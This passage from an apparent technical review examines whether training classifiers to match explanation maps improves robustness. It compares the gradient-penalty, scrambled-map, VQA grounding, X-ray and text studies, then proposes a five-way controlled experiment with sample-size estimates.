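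$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

The gradient of the score is z, so the same expression also measures how closely the gradient map aligns with the image. In this model, a more robust classifier by definition has a more image-like gradient map.

The rule holds only loosely in real networks. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet with plain gradient penalties of different strengths, and the typical alignment between saliency map and image rose with adversarial robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. None of these networks was trained to match a target explanation. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients resemble image structure most in moderately robust networks and less in excessively robust ones.

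### Separating direction from size

The 2019 comparison of genuine and scrambled maps by Noack and colleagues comes closest to the experiment needed here. Their loss treats the direction and the size of the gradient separately:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda_d \cos(g_c, I) + \lambda_m \|g_c\|$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the correct class's score and I is a target map. To make the targets, they first trained a network adversarially. For each picture they averaged its gradients over 50 noisy copies, a method called SmoothGrad, and set values close to the mean to zero. For comparison they also used its plain gradients, maps from an ordinary network, and SmoothGrad maps with the pixels scrambled.

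The table gives accuracies in per cent. The attacks on digits could change each pixel by 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. The gradient penalty covers the scores of all classes.

| Training | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 9.3 | 95.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.1 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps | 98.2 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
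| Robust network's plain gradients | 98.1 | 64.0 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 8.2 |
| Robust SmoothGrad maps, scrambled | 97.3 | 54.4 | 85.7 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps | 98.0 | 56.0 | 84.4 | 28.0 | 1.8 |

The content of the maps seems to matter little in some tests and a lot in others. The scrambled maps kept 78% of the gain on digits, 62% on CIFAR-10 under the weaker attack and 13% under the stronger one. They kept 89% under a mild attack that limits the overall length of the change to the image.

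Another experiment on digits gives better evidence that the content of the target maps matters. Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each map, training three networks at each level. As the scrambling increased, the gradients became smaller and accuracy under attack fell. If smaller gradients alone explained the robustness, accuracy under attack should have risen. Clean accuracy also fell, from 98.1% to 97.4%, but by much less than accuracy under attack.

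They credit both suppressing the gradient and using good maps to guide which features the classifier relies on. The evidence for the second factor is weaker because the comparison with scrambled maps has a flaw.

They tuned $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ for the robust network's plain gradients and reused the values for every other target, so the scrambled maps had no tuning of their own. The scrambled maps may also do harm, because the direction term pushes the network just as hard towards a meaningless pattern. A run with the size term alone would show how much harm, but they don't report one. The closest substitute is the gradient penalty, which they tuned separately. It gave less protection than the genuine maps under every attack, even though its gradients were smaller.

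The benefit may come from copying a robust network rather than from having sensible explanations, since on CIFAR-10 an ordinary network's maps worked no better than scrambled ones. Noack and colleagues reply that the copy sometimes beat the original. On digits with changes of up to 0.25, the copy reached 41.2%, against 32.1% for the network that supplied the maps. On CIFAR-10 under the 4/255 attack, however, the original reached 59.4% and the copy 46.6%. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) proposes a similar cosine loss that avoids copying a robust network by taking its targets from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. The edge-map experiment of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed no robust network.

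Noack and colleagues tested only attacks, not common corruptions. Except in the graded scrambling experiment, they averaged accuracy over repeated attacks on the same network, so these averages don't capture variation between training runs.

### When random cues work as well

Scrambling made no difference in a study of visual question answering, where a program answers written questions about pictures. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that use gradients to make a model more sensitive to the picture regions people consider relevant. The test set, VQA-CPv2, has different answer frequencies from the training set, so a model that has only learned the usual answer to each type of question does badly.

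The model scored 40.1% without either method. The table gives its accuracy with them, averaged over five runs.

| Regions marked as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Those people considered irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training set, and HINT and SCR also lowered it from 64.4% to 61.3% on a version of the test without the change in answer frequencies. The methods seem to have worked by making the model rely less on the usual answers.

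Models trained with human cues relied on relevant regions more often than the other versions did, but 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's still depended most on a region outside the three most relevant. Accuracy rose by eight or nine points, and this gain was largely unrelated to the slight improvement in the explanations.

### Better generalisation without better maps

Viviano and colleagues found a weak link between better maps and better generalisation on two X-ray tasks, using ResNet-18s trained with ten seeds per method. In the task of detecting enlarged hearts, 90% of the ill patients in the training set came from one hospital collection, and the test set reversed this. In the pneumonia task, they did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They also made versions of both datasets without these correlations.

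They compared five methods:

- Shuffled background: train on copies in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order.
- Feature matching: penalise differences between the network's features for the original and for the copy with a shuffled background.
- Adversarial matching: train a second network to tell those features apart, and the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask: penalise the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
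- Ross's penalty: the original masked gradient penalty.

In the table, AUC is the score described earlier for the skin lesions, with 0.5 meaning chance. "Overlap" measures how closely the highest-scoring pixels of an integrated-gradients map match the mask, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Training | Heart, shift: AUC | Overlap | Heart, no shift: AUC | Pneumonia, shift: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia, no shift: AUC |
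|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Feature matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Viviano and colleagues conclude that mask methods help under data shift but otherwise hurt. This holds for feature matching, which did much better on shifted pneumonia images and much worse on both unshifted datasets. The two gradient penalties did almost no harm on unshifted data, but Ross's penalty didn't help on shifted data.

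Better maps did not reliably accompany better predictions. Feature matching raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On the heart data, shuffling the background gave the best AUC but improved the overlap only slightly.

One weakness is that the validation set had the same reversed correlation as the test set, so every method was tuned for the shift it would face. Masks are also limited because they can show only where the evidence is, and Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. Noise and blur seem likely examples, since they affect the whole image.

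### Stable explanations and stable predictions

Some penalties aim for explanations that stay the same when the picture changes slightly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested whether this property moves together with resistance to attack. They added a term to adversarial training:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta) - I(x)\|^2$$

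where I is the attribution map and ζ is random noise. A positive λ rewards steady maps and a negative λ rewards unsteady ones. To measure explanation robustness, they altered each picture to make its map resemble that of another picture, then recorded the distance that remained between the two maps. A larger remaining distance counts as a more robust explanation.

For a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack was between 10.7% and 10.8% for all three versions (λ positive, negative or zero), and clean accuracy was about 26%. The remaining distance ranged from 1.4 to 3.0 in the paper's units. Most other datasets and networks gave similar results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, however, steadier maps accompanied a 13-point gain in accuracy under attack in one network and an 11-point loss in another. Even without the extra term, the first network was more accurate on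 attacked pictures than on clean ones, which suggests a fault in its training or testing.

Rewarding steady maps unexpectedly lowered the measured robustness of the explanations. This is probably because the distance is not adjusted for the size of the maps, and small maps are always close together. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's distance before the attack was 32.0 with adversarial training alone, 12.0 with a positive λ and 70.2 with a negative one. The attack closed 32%, 33% and 48% of those distances, respectively. The explanations with the highest measured robustness, those from the negative λ, were therefore the easiest to manipulate in proportional terms. The study still shows that accuracy under attack can stay constant while the maps change a lot, but some of that change is only in their scale.

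Explanations can also become steadier without a penalty term. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, did this by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature h, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by |1 − ηh|. If h is more than 2/η, that distance grows with each step, so training with a large learning rate can settle only where the curvature is low. This limits curvature with respect to the parameters, but the first layer multiplies pixels by weights, so a small change to the picture acts much like a small change to those weights. Under some idealised assumptions, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a larger learning rate therefore also lowers the curvature with respect to the pixels.

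They tested this on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They measured how much an attack can change the direction of the gradient map, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 2 (complete reversal).

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | Map change | Vision transformer: accuracy | Map change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
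| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |

The gradient penalty did about as well but took roughly four times as long to train. The larger learning rate often did not stabilise maps made from a transformer's attention weights. These weights must add up to one, and training with large steps concentrates them on fewer patches, so an attack can change them more.

Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test whether the networks with steadier maps classify corrupted pictures better. Their result matters for experiments that test this, because a difference in learning rate between two methods can change both accuracy and explanations. Jiao and colleagues compared methods trained with different learning rates on ImageNet-C.

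### Matching the map without changing the evidence

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for a subtler failure in text classifiers. They trained a model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, penalising it for relying on words that people had not marked as relevant. They used one attribution method for the penalty and checked the result with others. They ran 15 seeds per method.

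When the penalty used the last layer's attention weights, their score for matching the human choices rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. The score barely changed (57.5 to 57.8) when measured with DecompX, a method that traces contributions through the whole network. The model had apparently reduced the penalty by changing its last layer, and kept using the same words in the layers below.

Ferreira and colleagues then forced the penalty close to its minimum and used attention combined across all layers, which is harder to satisfy superficially. This time the DecompX score rose to 81.3, so the model really did seem to rely more on the marked words. It also became worse at classifying reviews from other sources:

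| Training | Film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Last-layer penalty | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| All-layer penalty, near its minimum | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

Scores are F1 averaged over the two classes. The version that left the evidence almost unchanged did best. Part of its advantage came from avoiding a few very bad runs, which is useful but not what the method was designed to do.

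This check carries over easily from sentiment in text to blur in photographs, even though the two problems are very different. If a penalty uses gradient maps, researchers can measure what the network relies on by covering parts of the picture instead of using gradients again.

### A five-way comparison

No published study appears to have compared explanation-based regularisation with both a gradient penalty and scrambled explanations on common corruptions, using repeated seeds. Jiao and colleagues tested seven explanation-based methods on ImageNet-C, but included neither control. Kozyra and Reinert compared a gradient penalty with TASER on CIFAR-10-C over three seeds, but TASER does not use attribution maps. The X-SHIELD study had a good random control but did not test on corrupted images.

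A fair experiment would train the same network in five ways:

| Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Plain | The accuracy of a well-tuned ordinary network |
| Noise training | Whether a simpler remedy does as well |
| Gradient penalty, with the same average gradient norm as the explanation penalty | Lower sensitivity |
| Explanation penalty | |
| Same penalty with shuffled explanations | Everything about the penalty except its content |

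Shuffling needs some thought, because the right kind depends on the penalty. Suppose a mask covers a fraction q of the pixels, and the program scrambles it afresh at every step. Each pixel then has a chance q of counting, and the average penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i m_i g_i^2\Big] = \lambda q\,\|g\|^2$$

This is a plain gradient penalty of strength λq, so the experiment would contain the same control twice. Swapping whole masks between pictures is better because it keeps their usual shapes and positions and removes only the link between each mask and its own picture. For target maps, swapping is better than scrambling the pixels for the same reason. For a penalty that requires maps to follow a flipped picture, the control could instead require a match with the map of a different picture.

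Matching the gradient norm also takes care, because confident predictions or scaled-down scores can make a gradient small without making the network more robust. A useful check is the ratio that Etmann and colleagues use to estimate the distance to the boundary:

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

where c is the predicted class. Rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged. If two networks have equal gradient norms but very different values of this ratio, their sensitivity is not really matched.

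The gradient penalty has only one adjustable strength, so it usually cannot match both the gradient norm and the clean accuracy of the network trained with the explanation penalty. A practical solution is to train each method at several strengths and plot corrupted accuracy against clean accuracy, so that the methods can be compared at the same clean accuracy. The plot can also mark the gradient-penalty run that matches the explanation-penalty network's gradient norm.

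Each method should get the same number of trial settings, including the learning rate, and the shuffled version needs its own tuning. With eight settings and three seeds each, tuning takes 120 runs. The number of final runs depends on how much the results vary. The eight seeds in *Suppress and Diversify* had a standard deviation of 1.0 points on ImageNet-C. With that much variation, a standard calculation gives these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two methods:

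| True difference | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 |
| 1 point | 17 |
| 0.5 points | 64 |

That is feasible for small networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, briefly fine-tuning a shared pretrained network would be more realistic, though it would support a narrower conclusion.

### Reading the results

The patterns below refer to accuracy on corrupted pictures at equal clean accuracy.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
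|---|---|
| Explanation, shuffled and gradient penalties tie, and all beat plain training | Lower sensitivity accounts for the gain |
| The explanation penalty beats both the shuffled version and the gradient penalty | The content of the explanations helps |
| Explanation and shuffled penalties tie, and both beat the gradient penalty | Something else about the penalty helps, such as lower curvature or a looser fit to the training labels |
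| Explanation and gradient penalties tie, and both beat the shuffled version | Wrong explanations do harm, and right ones add nothing to lower sensitivity |
| The explanation penalty ties with plain training | The penalty does not improve robustness |

A statistical test that finds no difference is not enough to show that two methods perform equally well. With 17 runs per method and a standard deviation of 1.0 points, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.7 points either way, so the test could easily miss an effect of half a point.

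The results may also differ between corruptions. Lower sensitivity should help most under noise and may do harm under severe fog or low contrast, as noise training did. If the explanation penalty also beats the gradient penalty under fog and blur, a small mismatch in gradient size would be less likely to be the cause.

Noise training could beat the explanation penalty even if the content of the explanations matters, so comparing the two only tests whether the penalty is worth using alone. Adding the penalty to noise training, and comparing the result with the same setup using shuffled explanations, would show whether the penalty is worth using at all.
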